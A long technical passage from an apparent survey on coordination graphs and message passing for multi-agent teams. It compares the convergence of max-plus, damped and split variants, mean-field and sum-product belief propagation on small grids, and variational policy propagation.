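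Zivan and colleagues describe a general explanation, published in 2001 by Forney and other researchers, of when max-plus converges. Each number in a message is the cost of a route that runs backwards through the graph, one edge per round, and assigns an action to every agent it visits. After many rounds, the route has circled the cycle many times, and the lowest-cost route repeats one pattern. Max-plus converges if this pattern assigns each agent the same action on every visit, and oscillates otherwise.

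In the triangle, the route with the lowest penalty alternates between left and right. It never has a matching pair, so its only penalty is 0.1 every six steps, when agent 1 goes right. But because the triangle has an odd number of agents, this route has agent 1 going left on one lap and right on the next, whereas a real agent has to choose one action. A route that keeps each agent's action the same has at least one matching pair per lap, so its penalty is at least 2 every six steps, and the messages follow the alternating route instead.

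A fourth agent would solve the problem. In a ring of four, the alternating route assigns left, right, left and right on every lap, and the agents make these correct choices from the second round onwards. The messages don't settle until round 40, because agent 1's preference now returns with the same sign and each lap adds another 0.1 until the cut-off at 1. By then, agent 1's sum favours left by 2.1, which makes left look nearly certain, although going right would leave the team only 0.1 worse off.

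### Several cycles and growing evidence

With more than one cycle, evidence can multiply. Zivan and colleagues use a figure of eight, in which agents 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle and agents 2, 4 and 5 form the other.

Suppose agent 1 sends agent 2 a message that includes a cost $A$. Agent 2 then includes $A$ in its messages to agents 3, 4 and 5. One copy travels round the first triangle and back to agent 2, while the other two travel round the second triangle in opposite directions. Three rounds later, agent 2 receives $A$ from agents 1, 4 and 5, so its next message to agent 3 contains $3A$. After another trip it contains $9A$, and after ten trips $59{,}049A$. The earliest costs are multiplied the most, although they entered the messages when the agents had barely exchanged any information.

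Much of this growth affects all of the receiver's actions equally, so it doesn't change which one the receiver chooses. Within a message, the values of two actions can't differ by more than the largest difference that the payoffs on that edge could make. But a slight early preference can grow quickly up to that limit, and then it weighs as much as a strong one.

### How good is a fixed point?

The messages sometimes settle even on a graph with many cycles. Weiss and Freeman, in *On the optimality of solutions of the max-product belief propagation algorithm*, analyzed this case for max-product, which is max-plus with products of probabilities in place of sums of payoffs. They proved that if the messages reach a fixed point without ties, the resulting joint action beats every alternative in which the agents who change their actions form separate pieces of the graph, each with at most one cycle.

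This property is much stronger than a Nash equilibrium, which only rules out improvements by a single agent. On the five-by-five grid of traffic lights, for example, the top row and the first, third and fifth columns together form a tree of 17 lights. At a fixed point without ties, no simultaneous change of all 17 could raise the total payoff. On a graph with a single cycle, the guarantee covers every group of agents, so the joint action is optimal.

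The guarantee is weakest for densely connected teams. If every pair of agents shares an edge, any four agents form several overlapping loops, so the theorem rules out only improvements that change the actions of at most three agents. In a fully connected DCG with eight agents, it doesn't cover most alternative joint actions. It also doesn't apply if the messages keep changing.

Some changes to the message rule give stronger guarantees. Tree-reweighted message passing weights the edges according to how often they appear in a collection of trees that together cover the graph. Weiss, Yanover and Meltzer (2012), in *MAP Estimation, Linear Programming and Belief Propagation with Convex Free Energies*, point out that if its final sums have no ties, the joint action is optimal on any graph. For agents with two actions each, Kolmogorov and Wainwright (2012), in *On the optimality of tree-reweighted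 max-product message-passing*, prove that a suitable fixed point can give the optimal actions of some agents even when it leaves the others undecided. They also prove that such a fixed point always gives an optimal joint action if the costs are submodular, which for two actions roughly means that neighbours do better by matching, the opposite of the triangle's costs.

### Subtracting the mean and damping

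The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean from each message before sending it, so that (5, 6) becomes (−0.5, 0.5). DCG can do this, and Böhmer and colleagues write that it often leads to convergence on graphs with cycles. Subtracting the mean stops the numbers from growing without limit, but it leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so the agents make the same choices in every round as they would without it. It would therefore not stop the oscillation in the triangle, where we tracked only the differences.

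Damping changes the choices themselves. Each agent sends a mixture of its previous message and the newly calculated one, $\hat\mu$:

$$\mu^{(k+1)} = \lambda\, \mu^{(k)} + (1-\lambda)\, \hat\mu^{(k+1)}.$$

The damping factor $\lambda$ is the weight of the old message, so $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary max-plus. Weiss and Freeman note that if damped messages converge, they converge to a fixed point of the undamped rule, so their guarantee still applies.

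Damping makes the messages in the triangle converge to −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, in the order of the table's columns. But agent 1's sum is then 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the sums of agents 2 and 3 are also 0, so the messages don't help any agent choose an action. Giving agents 2 and 3 small random preferences wouldn't break these ties either, because the fixed point would cancel those preferences in the same way.

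Damping also slows convergence, even on a tree. *Governing convergence of Max-sum on DCOPs through damping and splitting* (Cohen, Galiki and Zivan, 2020) gives an example in which four agents in a line must all choose the same action, $a$ or $b$. A table at one end assigns a cost of $C$ to $a$, and a table at the other end assigns a cost of $C-1$ to $b$. With $C = 100$, the agents should choose $b$, but the agent at the $b$ end learns this only when it receives a message with a cost above 99 for $a$. If the sender uses a damping factor of 0.9, the cost in its message after $t$ rounds is $100(1 - 0.9^t)$, which first exceeds 99 after 44 rounds. Without damping, the first message would contain the full cost.

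Damped max-plus provably still reaches the optimum on every tree, but takes longer. This is reassuring because agents that know only their own neighbours can't tell whether the graph is a tree, and so can't tell whether they need damping.

### Splitting the costs

Cohen and colleagues also tried splitting each table of costs into two tables that add up to the original. This leaves the total cost of each joint action unchanged, but each half-table has less weight relative to the messages that arrive from elsewhere, so the agents change their choices sooner. If the table at the far end of the line is split evenly, the message only has to exceed 49.5, which takes seven rounds instead of 44.

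However, splitting adds cycles, because the two tables connect the same agents twice. A single pair of agents still finds its optimum in the first round if every entry is split in the same proportion, such as half and half. But if the proportion varies randomly from entry to entry, the best actions can differ between the two tables. Cohen and colleagues generated 20,000 such graphs with a single cycle, and in many of them the messages did not converge.

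### Keeping the best joint action so far

After each round, the agents can work out which joint action the messages imply, calculate its total payoff, and remember the best one so far. They can then choose that action instead of acting on their latest messages, as DCG does. In the triangle, this would preserve the optimal joint action from round 1, however long the messages kept oscillating.

A central computer can do this easily. Separate agents need additional communication, because they have to tell their neighbours which actions they would choose, add up the payoffs across the team, and spread the news when a joint action sets a new record. Cohen and colleagues used an existing method for this and tested it on four kinds of problem:

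| Problem | Size | Choices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 or 100 agents, with 10% or 70% of pairs connected | 10 | 0 to 10 for each combination |
| Scale-free network, with a few highly connected agents | 50 agents | 10 | 0 to 99 for each combination |
| Graph colouring | 50 agents, with 5% of pairs connected | 3 | 10 if neighbours match |
| Meeting scheduling | 90 agents in 20 meetings | 20 | 1 for each double-booked agent |

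They generated 50 instances of each problem and ran every method for 5,000 rounds, with damping factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One of the methods compared was a local search in which agents switch to a better action with probability 0.7. Another, Max-sum_ADVP, is a version of max-plus that guarantees convergence by sending messages in only one direction at a time.

Ordinary max-plus did badly. With a damping factor of 0.9, its joint actions in the final rounds were about as good as the two competitors' on sparse random problems with 50 agents, and better on dense ones. With 100 agents they were worse. In most cases the damped messages had still not converged after 5,000 rounds.

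When Cohen and colleagues instead compared the best joint action each method had found at any point, damped max-plus now did better than both competitors on the random problems and the scale-free networks, including on the problems with 100 agents. Damping reduced the wild swings of ordinary max-plus to smaller ones, which took the agents through many good joint actions without stopping at any. Even in runs that converged, the agents had often passed through a better joint action than the final one.

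Graph colouring gives the clearest evidence that messages can converge more often without leading to a better joint action. The messages converged much more often with a damping factor of 0.9 than with 0.5 or 0.7, but the best joint action found with 0.9 was worse. When a run with 0.9 didn't converge, it soon settled into a small repeating pattern, while the lower factors kept leading the agents to new joint actions.

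These problems were too large to solve exactly in a reasonable time, so the results show which method did better but not how close any of them came to the optimum. Also, 5,000 rounds are a lot for a single decision, since traffic lights that act every five seconds would have to complete a round every millisecond.

Splitting the costs speeds up convergence. In a second set of tests that ran for 2,000 rounds, damped max-plus on evenly split costs converged within a few tens of rounds, and its joint actions were good enough to use without remembering earlier ones. An uneven split, with 95% of each cost in one table and 5% in the other, took longer but eventually did better. On random problems with 20% of pairs connected, it overtook the even split after about 500 rounds. Splitting without damping was worse than local search.

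### When does damping lead to the optimum?

Zivan and colleagues study when damping works on graphs with several cycles. They extend the lowest-cost repeating route to a tree of costs, which traces a number in a message back to all the costs that went into it. They prove that a large enough damping factor removes the influence of the earliest costs. If the remaining pattern assigns each agent the same action throughout, the messages converge to the optimal joint action.

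The condition is essential, and the triangle doesn't meet it. Trees whose cost tables have each been split in fixed proportions always meet it. This fits the fast convergence that Cohen and colleagues observed with even splits, although most of their graphs were not trees before splitting.

One example has three agents in a line, with both cost tables split evenly. The best joint action costs 130. Without damping, the messages never settle. With a damping factor of 0.7, they converge to the optimum after 23 rounds, but with 0.3 they converge after 19 rounds to a joint action that costs 132. This suboptimal result is compatible with Weiss and Freeman's guarantee, because the two joint actions differ for all three agents, and splitting the tables connects these agents in two loops.

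According to the proof, $\lambda$ is large enough if $1 - \lambda < 1/(2d)$, where $d$ is the largest number of connections at any node. In the example, the middle agent is connected to four half-tables, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.875, although 0.7 was enough. The proof seems to have a gap. Its claim that an early cost loses at least half its influence in every round is based only on the newly calculated part of each message, but with a damping factor of 0.9, 90% of the old message also survives the next round. The threshold is therefore a rough guide at best. Zivan and colleagues also warn that damped messages often converge to joint actions that aren't optimal.

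### Learning how much to damp

The best damping factor differs between problems, and finding it takes trial and error. *Deep Attentive Belief Propagation* (Deng, Kong and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to set it. In every round, a recurrent network processes the messages so far, and a GNN combines the result with the structure of the graph. The network then computes a separate damping factor for each message and the weight the sender gives each of its neighbours.

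The network trains on the problem it is used to solve, without examples of correct solutions. The loss is the expected cost if each agent chose its action at random, with a higher probability for actions its messages favour. Training uses only the rounds that led to the best joint actions, and the method returns the best joint action found in any round.

Across four kinds of problem, the messages converged within 1,000 rounds in an average of 96.25% of instances, and the solutions were considerably better than those of competing methods. The loss doesn't reward convergence directly, so the high rate is a by-product of seeking low-cost solutions. But unequal weights for neighbours, unlike damping, change the fixed points, so the guarantees for trees and for fixed points of ordinary max-plus no longer apply. Training a network from scratch for every decision would also be slow for agents that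 must act every few seconds.

### Ten rounds and a damping factor of 0.3

Agents that act continuously can usually run only a few rounds of max-plus. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) trained up to ten simulated agents to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. As in DCG, a shared network produces the payoffs for each pair of agents, but here each pair gets two tables, one for covering landmarks and one for avoiding collisions. The designer can reweight the tables after training to make the team more or less cautious.

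The agents exchange messages for ten rounds with a damping factor of 0.3, then act on the final messages. A factor of 0.9 worked best in most of Cohen and colleagues' tests, but the much lower value makes sense with so few rounds. If the newly calculated message stayed the same, a damped message that started at zero would reach only 65% of its value after ten rounds with a factor of 0.9, but practically all of it with 0.3.

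Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the graph has many cycles, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that the messages may not converge. They report that ten rounds of messages still gave nearly optimal joint actions for teams of up to ten agents. Their theoretical bound on the error in the team's estimated value includes a separate term for mistakes made by max-plus. This term is zero on a tree, but on other graphs the bound divides the error in a single decision by $1 - \gamma$. With their discount factor of 0.99, a small error could therefore be multiplied by 100.

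With three agents, the team covered 70 to 82% of the landmarks with a reported safety of 93 to 99%. None of the competing methods, including DCG, achieved this combination. But the new method also separates the two goals and assigns credit differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much damping contributed. With ten agents, a method that uses no max-plus messages covered about as many landmarks at some settings, though its results varied much more between test runs.

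## Do different message rules settle on the same joint policy?

Max-plus searches for the single best joint action. Two other rules, both rooted in statistical physics, pass probabilities instead, so each agent ends up with a probability for each of its actions. These two rules can settle on different joint policies from the same payoffs. On the small task below, one settles on a joint policy that earns −2.3 and the other on one that earns −6. From a bad start, the rule that reached −2.3 can instead keep flipping forever, earning about −9.7.

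### Nine agents that should agree

Nine agents stand on a three-by-three grid, and each goes left or right. The team's reward starts at 0 and drops by 1 for every pair of neighbours that choose differently. The grid has 12 such pairs, so the reward falls to −12 if the choices alternate in a checkerboard pattern. It stays at 0 if all nine agents go the same way, so "everyone left" and "everyone right" are equally good.

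A rule that passes probabilities needs a joint policy to aim at. The usual target is a Markov random field,

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(q(a)/\tau\big),$$

where $q(a)$ is the total payoff, a sum of terms $f_i$ for single agents and $f_{ij}$ for neighbours, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The variational method that Chao Qu and others proposed as an alternative to NeurComm starts from a joint policy of this form. The number $\tau$ is the entropy weight. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how random a policy is, and $\pi^*$ gives the best trade-off between reward and randomness. More precisely, it minimises the Gibbs free energy, which Leisenberger, Knoll and Pernkopf (2024), in *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation*, write in two ways. In the notation used here, they are

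$$F(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[q(a)] - \tau H(\pi) = \tau\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \tau\log Z.$$

The divergence $D$ is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only minimum.

With $\tau = 1$, each extra mismatch makes a joint action about 2.7 times less likely. If the team drew whole joint actions from $\pi^*$, it would earn −2.5 on average, and all nine agents would agree 30% of the time. But each agent draws its action separately, so it needs its own probabilities, and the two rules compute these differently.

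### Replying to the neighbours' probabilities

The mean-field approximation looks for the product of independent policies with the lowest free energy. Each agent sends its neighbours its current action probabilities, and each then computes its best reply:

$$\pi_i(a_i) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[f_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j)\, f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big]\Big).$$

*Wasserstein Contraction of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (Caprio, Corenflos and Power, 2026) gives this update for random fields whose terms involve at most two variables. The message has the same content as a policy fingerprint in NeurComm, but the agents can exchange it many times before acting, and a fixed formula determines how they use it. The update's fixed points are the stationary points of $F$ among independent policies, where small changes to the agents' probabilities leave $F$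 unchanged to first order.

With two actions, one number per agent is enough. Let $m_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ goes right minus the probability that it goes left. On the grid, the update becomes

$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} m_j\Big),$$

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two neighbours choose differently with probability $(1 - m_i m_j)/2$.

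Uniform play, in which every agent tosses a fair coin, is a fixed point because the update leaves every $m_i$ at 0, but it is unstable. Tanh barely changes small numbers, so near this point each round multiplies the agents' leanings by half the grid's adjacency matrix, which records which agents are neighbours. The adjacency matrix's largest eigenvalue is $2\sqrt{2}$, so a shared leaning grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per round, doubling every two rounds until tanh limits it. The table starts with every agent leaning slightly to the right.

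| Round | Corners | Sides | Centre | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −5.9 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 | −5.2 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −3.0 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | −2.4 |
| Fixed point | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | −2.3 |

At the fixed point, a corner agent goes right 84% of the time and the centre agent 96%, because the centre has more neighbours to match. If the agents start by leaning left, they reach the mirror-image fixed point. Both fixed points have a free energy of −0.88, compared with −0.24 for uniform play and −1.89 for $\pi^*$. Both earn slightly more reward than $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ trades some reward for more randomness.

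### Leaving out the receiver

In the mean-field update, an agent's leaning influences its neighbours and comes straight back to it in their replies. Sum-product belief propagation removes this echo in the same way as max-plus, by leaving the receiver's own message out:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) \propto \sum_{a_i}\exp\Big(\frac{f_i(a_i)+f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\Big)\prod_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i,\, k\neq j}\mu_{ki}(a_i).$$

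After the last round, agent $i$ multiplies $\exp(f_i(a_i)/\tau)$ by all its incoming messages and rescales the result into probabilities, called its belief $b_i$. Letting $\tau$ shrink to zero turns the sum into a maximum and gives max-plus, as Werner (2011) explains in *Zero-Temperature Limit of a Convergent Algorithm to Minimize the Bethe Free Energy*.

Sum-product belief propagation also has a free energy. The Bethe free energy uses a belief $b_{ij}$ for each pair of neighbours as well as one for each agent:

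$$F_B = -\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{b_i}[f_i] - \sum_{\{i,j\}}\mathbb{E}_{b_{ij}}[f_{ij}] - \tau\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}}H(b_{ij}) - \sum_i (d_i-1)H(b_i)\Big].$$

An agent with $d_i$ neighbours appears in $d_i$ pairs, so the last term subtracts the $d_i - 1$ extra copies of its entropy. $F_B$ is the true free energy on a tree and an approximation on a graph with cycles. Welling and Teh (2001), in *Belief Optimization for Binary Networks*, credit Yedidia and others with discovering that the fixed points of sum-product are exactly the stationary points of $F_B$. Werner, citing Heskes, adds that every stable fixed point is a local minimum of $F_B$, but that some local minima are unstable, so the messages would move away from them.

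For two actions, Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, reduce each message to one number $\nu_{ij}$, which is positive if the message favours going right. On the grid, the rule becomes

$$\tanh \nu_{ij} = \tanh\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\tanh\Big(\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i,\, k \neq j}\nu_{ki}\Big).$$

Uniform play is again a fixed point, but this time any deviation from it eventually shrinks to about 0.80 times its previous size each round. The agents therefore end up at uniform play from every starting point.

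The resulting probabilities exactly match each agent's probabilities under $\pi^*$. Swapping left and right for everyone leaves all payoffs unchanged, so under $\pi^*$ each agent goes right half the time. But when the nine agents choose independently with these probabilities, on average half of the neighbouring pairs mismatch and the team earns −6. All nine agree in only one of 256 decisions on average. The team would do just as well if each agent chose left or right at random, without exchanging any messages.

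The messages do contain useful information about pairs, but agents that draw their actions separately can't use it. The pair beliefs assign a 73% chance that two neighbours match, while the true average under $\pi^*$ is 79%.

The Bethe free energy at this point is −1.68, much closer to the true −1.89 than mean-field's −0.88. Sum-product is therefore the better approximation, even though it leads to worse play. Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, discuss the same disagreement for two variables from a statistician's perspective. They call uniform probabilities the statistically optimal solution and treat mean-field's departure from them as a failure, but that departure helps a team that has to agree on a direction.

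### When is there only one fixed point?

Mooij and Kappen's tests for sum-product use a standard form for two actions. With the actions written as $x_i = \pm 1$, the random field is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{\{i,j\}}J_{ij}x_ix_j + \sum_i\theta_i x_i\Big).$$

The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two neighbours should match and negative if they should differ, and $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s own preference. In the grid task, every coupling is $1/(2\tau)$ and every $\theta_i$ is 0.

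A change in one incoming message changes an outgoing message by at most $\tanh|J_{ij}|$ times as much. If every agent's couplings are equally strong, the simplest test for convergence is to multiply this factor by each agent's number of neighbours minus one. If the product is below 1 for every agent, the messages converge to a single fixed point wherever they start. With $\tau = 1$, the product is 0.46 for the corners, 0.92 for the sides and 1.39 for the centre, so the test fails at the centre.

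A second test follows the messages over several rounds. The centre can amplify a change, but the change then passes through the sides and corners, which weaken it. Mooij and Kappen build a matrix with a row and a column for each direction of each edge. Each entry is $\tanh|J_{ij}|$ if one message feeds into the other, and 0 otherwise. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, the messages again converge to a single fixed point from every start. On the grid, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{3}\tanh(\tfrac12) \approx 0.80$, so the guarantee holds. On a tree, it is 0 however strong the payoffs are.

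Caprio and colleagues prove the same kind of convergence for the mean-field rule if the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute couplings $|J_{ij}|$ is below 1. For the grid, the spectral radius is 1.41, so their guarantee doesn't apply, and the rule has three fixed points.

Whether the two rules agree therefore depends on the entropy weight $\tau$. On this grid, mean-field moves away from uniform play when $\tau$ falls below 1.41, and sum-product when it falls below 0.76. The table gives the expected reward if the agents all start out leaning to the right.

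| Entropy weight | Mean-field | Sum-product | Drawing whole joint actions from $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −6 | −4.4 |
| 1 | −2.3 | −6 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Team size also matters. On a five-by-five grid with the same payoffs and $\tau = 1$, sum-product's factor rises from 0.80 to about 1.1, so it would also pick a direction there.

When the guarantee fails, the outcome depends on the sign of the couplings. Mooij and Kappen describe four fully connected variables with equal couplings. If the couplings favor matching values, sum-product still converges, but there may be several fixed points. If they favor differing values and are strong enough, updating all the messages at once does not converge. The shorter version of their work, *Sufficient conditions for convergence of Loopy Belief Propagation* (2005), notes that the conditions seem to be sharp for two-action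 models in which all couplings have the same sign.

With mixed couplings, the guarantees cover far fewer cases. Mooij and Kappen generated 50,000 fully connected random fields with four variables, many of them with strong couplings. Their best test, which also uses the individual preferences $\theta_i$, guaranteed convergence in 39% of them. With eight variables, it did so in only 3%. The messages may well converge in many of the other cases, but these tests can't guarantee it in advance. Strong individual preferences help, because an agent that is nearly certain what to do hardly reacts to its neighbours.

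Welling and Teh instead force the process to settle by moving the beliefs downhill on the Bethe free energy, which always leads to a local minimum. They compared this method with sum-product on a ten-by-ten grid with random couplings. Where sum-product converged, the two methods usually gave the same answer. Sum-product failed to converge mainly when couplings were strong and individual preferences weak, and in those cases both methods estimated the probabilities badly. Welling and Teh conclude that the Bethe approximation probably becomes inaccurate before the choice of method makes much difference.

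Having a single fixed point doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. Leisenberger and colleagues show that as the entropy weight falls, the Bethe free energy is first convex, then non-convex with a single minimum, and finally has several minima. In their experiments, the Bethe approximation was mostly accurate in the convex stage, and the loss of convexity often gave a good estimate of where accuracy began to drop. They therefore dispute that a unique minimum explains the approximation's success. Knoll (2022), in *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation*, also shows that the lowest of several minima need not give the most accurate probabilities.

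### Everyone updating at once

The mean-field rule reached −2.3 because all nine agents started with the same leaning. Suppose instead that the agents at the corners and centre start fully committed to going right, and the four at the sides to going left. If the agents update at the same time, they all switch direction every round, like the two agents who kept copying each other at the doors.

The first update weakens the agents' leanings slightly, raising the reward from −12 to −10.5. The leanings then approach the same strengths as before (0.67, 0.81 and 0.93), but neighbours' leanings have opposite signs. The flipping never stops, and the reward stays near −9.7, far worse than the agents would get by tossing coins.

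This problem is also common when the agents start with random leanings. The corners and the centre have only sides as neighbours, and vice versa, so each group's leanings depend only on the other group's leanings in the previous round. This splits the exchange into two chains that never influence each other, and each chain settles on its own direction. If left and right are equally likely at the start, the two chains settle on opposite directions half the time, and the agents then flip forever.

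Updating one agent at a time rules out cycling. With the other agents' probabilities held constant, the free energy has exactly one minimum in the updating agent's own probabilities, and the update moves the agent there. Each update therefore lowers the free energy, unless the agent was already at its best reply and doesn't move. The agents can't cycle, because returning to earlier probabilities would raise the free energy again. This argument fails when all agents update at once, because each agent's reply is best only if its neighbours stay where they were. In the flipping grid, the free energy is about 6.5, compared with −0.24 for uniform play.

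Suppose the agents start from the same checkerboard but update one by one, row by row from the top left. After four passes through the grid, all nine lean right, and they go on to the fixed point that earns −2.3. Updating one by one is slow for large teams, but Caprio and colleagues point out that on sparse graphs one can colour the agents so that no two neighbours share a colour, then update all agents of one colour together. The grid needs two colours. If the corners and the centre update first, they see the four sides going left and lean left too. Everyone then leans left after one step, so the order of updates changes which convention the team adopts.

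Plummer and colleagues worked out the two-variable case completely, and their result applies to the two agents who must choose different doors to earn a team reward of 1. With an entropy weight above 0.5, mean-field always ends at uniform play. Below 0.5, it has two stable conventions, one for each way of assigning the doors. At a weight of about 0.42, agents that update in turn settle with one going right 83% of the time and the other 17%, so they choose different doors 72% of the time. If they update simultaneously and both start with a 30% chance of going right, that chance ends up swinging between 17% and 83% for both agents, and they choose different doors only 28% of the time.

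The difference also appears outside two-action problems. In *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference*, Pati (2026) fitted a statistical model with 50 unknown coefficients to 200 simulated observations. The coefficients settled within a few passes when updated in turn, but diverged when updated all at once.

Caprio and colleagues appear to contradict this when they write that the sequential and parallel versions converge or fail together, but they are referring to the bounds in their theorems, which use only the absolute strength of each coupling. If the bound is below 1, both versions converge, and the sequential one has the better guaranteed rate. If it is above 1, as on the grid, the theorems don't determine what either version will do, and the two can behave very differently.

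### A single fixed point cannot choose a convention

Sum-product's result on the grid follows from symmetry. Suppose a message rule treats the two actions alike, so that swapping left and right for every agent before a round only swaps them in the outcome. The mirror image of any fixed point is then also a fixed point. If there is only one fixed point, it must be its own mirror image, so every agent goes left exactly half the time. When the agents draw their actions independently, such a rule cannot do better than −6 on the grid.

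If a message rule is guaranteed to reach the same fixed point from every start, a team that needs a convention will fail to form one. Yet this guarantee is the most common kind of convergence proof for these rules. The two-door example shows the problem even more clearly. Two agents form a tree, so sum-product has a single fixed point at every entropy weight. Even if the designer lowers that weight to reduce randomness, the agents choose different doors only half the time.

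If there are several fixed points, the starting messages can break the tie. *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima* (2019) proves that if all neighbours should match and no agent prefers left, mean-field and sum-product each converge to the global minimum of their own free energy when every agent starts fully committed to going right. The guarantee can't extend to all teams in which some neighbours should differ, because even approximating the lowest mean-field free energy is NP-hard in general for such problems. On the three-by-three grid with $\tau = 1$, this start leads mean-field to its global minimum but doesn't change where sum-product converges.

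Giving every agent a small bonus for one action, such as an extra 0.01 for going right, breaks the tie in the payoffs. Under mean-field, agents that start at uniform play now all lean slightly right, and the lean grows until they reach the good fixed point. Under sum-product, the bonus raises each agent's probability of going right to only about 52%, and the team still loses 5.99 on average to mismatches.

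That small shift would be enough if each agent took its most probable action instead of drawing at random. All nine would then go right, so none would mismatch. The argument against a single fixed point is therefore weaker for teams that act this way, as many do in testing. These teams have a problem only if the probabilities are exactly equal, and then the outcome depends on how they break ties. If every agent picks the first action on its list, they succeed on the grid and fail at the two doors. Taking the most probable action can also lower the reward, as it does in the flipping grid, from −9.7 to −12.

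The argument also holds only if there is a tie. At a real junction one queue is usually longer than the other, which gives the agent a reason to prefer one setting. If the payoffs have a single best joint action, a single fixed point can be close to it. Training can also give left and right different weights, so a learned rule need not treat them alike. The network could then have a single fixed point at "everyone right" and reach it from every start. The convention would come from training, and the messages would only have to keep the agents to it.

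## Can a learned network be built to settle at a known answer?

Qu and colleagues proposed variational policy propagation (VPP) as an alternative to NeurComm, aiming to combine the flexibility of learned message rules with the easier analysis of fixed formulas. They start from a formula for the best joint policy, use the mean-field rule to approximate it, and let neural networks learn the unknown parts of that rule. If every step of the argument holds, the learned messages approach a known answer.

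### From local rewards to a random field

In VPP, the team maximises its reward plus its entropy:

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\Big(\sum_i r_{i,t} + \tau H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The entropy weight $\tau$ is 0.2 in the experiments. For any goal of this kind, the best joint policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return, including later entropy, if the team takes joint action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. There are far too many joint actions to list.

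To shorten the list, Qu and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on the situation and on the actions of the agent and its neighbours. From this they derive that

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \psi_i(s, a_i, a_{\mathcal{N}_i})\Big),$$

which is a Markov random field with one term per neighbourhood. The saving is enormous. The 25 traffic lights have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ joint actions, but a light and its four neighbours have only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations of settings, so fewer than 80,000 numbers describe the whole policy in a given situation.

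The proof works backwards from the last time step. No future rewards remain at that step, so $Q$ is the sum of the current rewards, and each $\psi_i$ equals $r_i/\tau$. For each earlier step, Qu and colleagues assume that the formula holds at all later steps and deduce that it holds there too.

### From a random field to network layers

Drawing joint actions from a random field is slow, so Qu and colleagues approximate the field with the mean-field rule, in which each agent repeatedly updates its own action probabilities in response to its neighbours'. The agents can't apply this rule directly, because nobody knows the payoffs $\psi$. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, each update also requires an integral over a neighbour's possible actions.

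VPP therefore replaces agent $j$'s probabilities $q_j$ with a vector, the average of some features $\phi$ of its actions:

$$\mu_j = \sum_{a_j} q_j(a_j)\,\phi(a_j).$$

Suppose $\phi$ is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. An agent that goes left 80% of the time then has the vector (0.8, 0.2), which gives both probabilities. But if $\phi$ recorded only a steering angle, a car that always drives straight would have the same vector as one that swerves left or right with equal probability. The derivation assumes that different probabilities always give different vectors.

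Since each reply depends on the neighbours only through their probabilities, one can rewrite the mean-field rule as a rule for updating these vectors. A neural network takes its place. In the simplest version, a round is

$$\mu_i^{(k+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 s + W_2 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\mu_j^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. As Qu and colleagues point out, this is an ordinary GNN layer. Their experiments use attention instead of the plain sum, and the agents also send each other vectors that describe their local states, because no agent observes the whole situation.

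Qu and colleagues then unroll the rule by writing out a small number of rounds as successive network layers. Two rounds are standard in their experiments. A final layer turns each agent's vector into action probabilities, and training adjusts all the layers together. Qu and colleagues also derive a second version from sum-product belief propagation.

Nothing in these layers forces them to compute the mean-field reply for any particular payoffs. The link to the mean-field answer comes from the training loss, which in the notation used here is

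$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \prod_i q_i}\Big[\tau\sum_i \log q_i(a_i \mid s) - \sum_i Q_i(s, a_i, a_{\mathcal{N}_i})\Big].$$

This is the mean-field free energy, with learned estimates $Q_i$ in place of the payoffs. Training therefore pushes the network's output towards the mean-field optimum even if its layers work nothing like the mean-field rule. The same loss would push any network with the same information and kind of output towards that target. The unrolled layers may make the target easier to learn, but they don't guarantee that the network will learn it.

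### What VPP adds to DGN and NeurComm

Qu and colleagues object that DGN's agents still decide independently and that nobody knows what NeurComm's messages would converge to. They consider coordination graphs rigorous, but limited to discrete actions and too slow for large teams.

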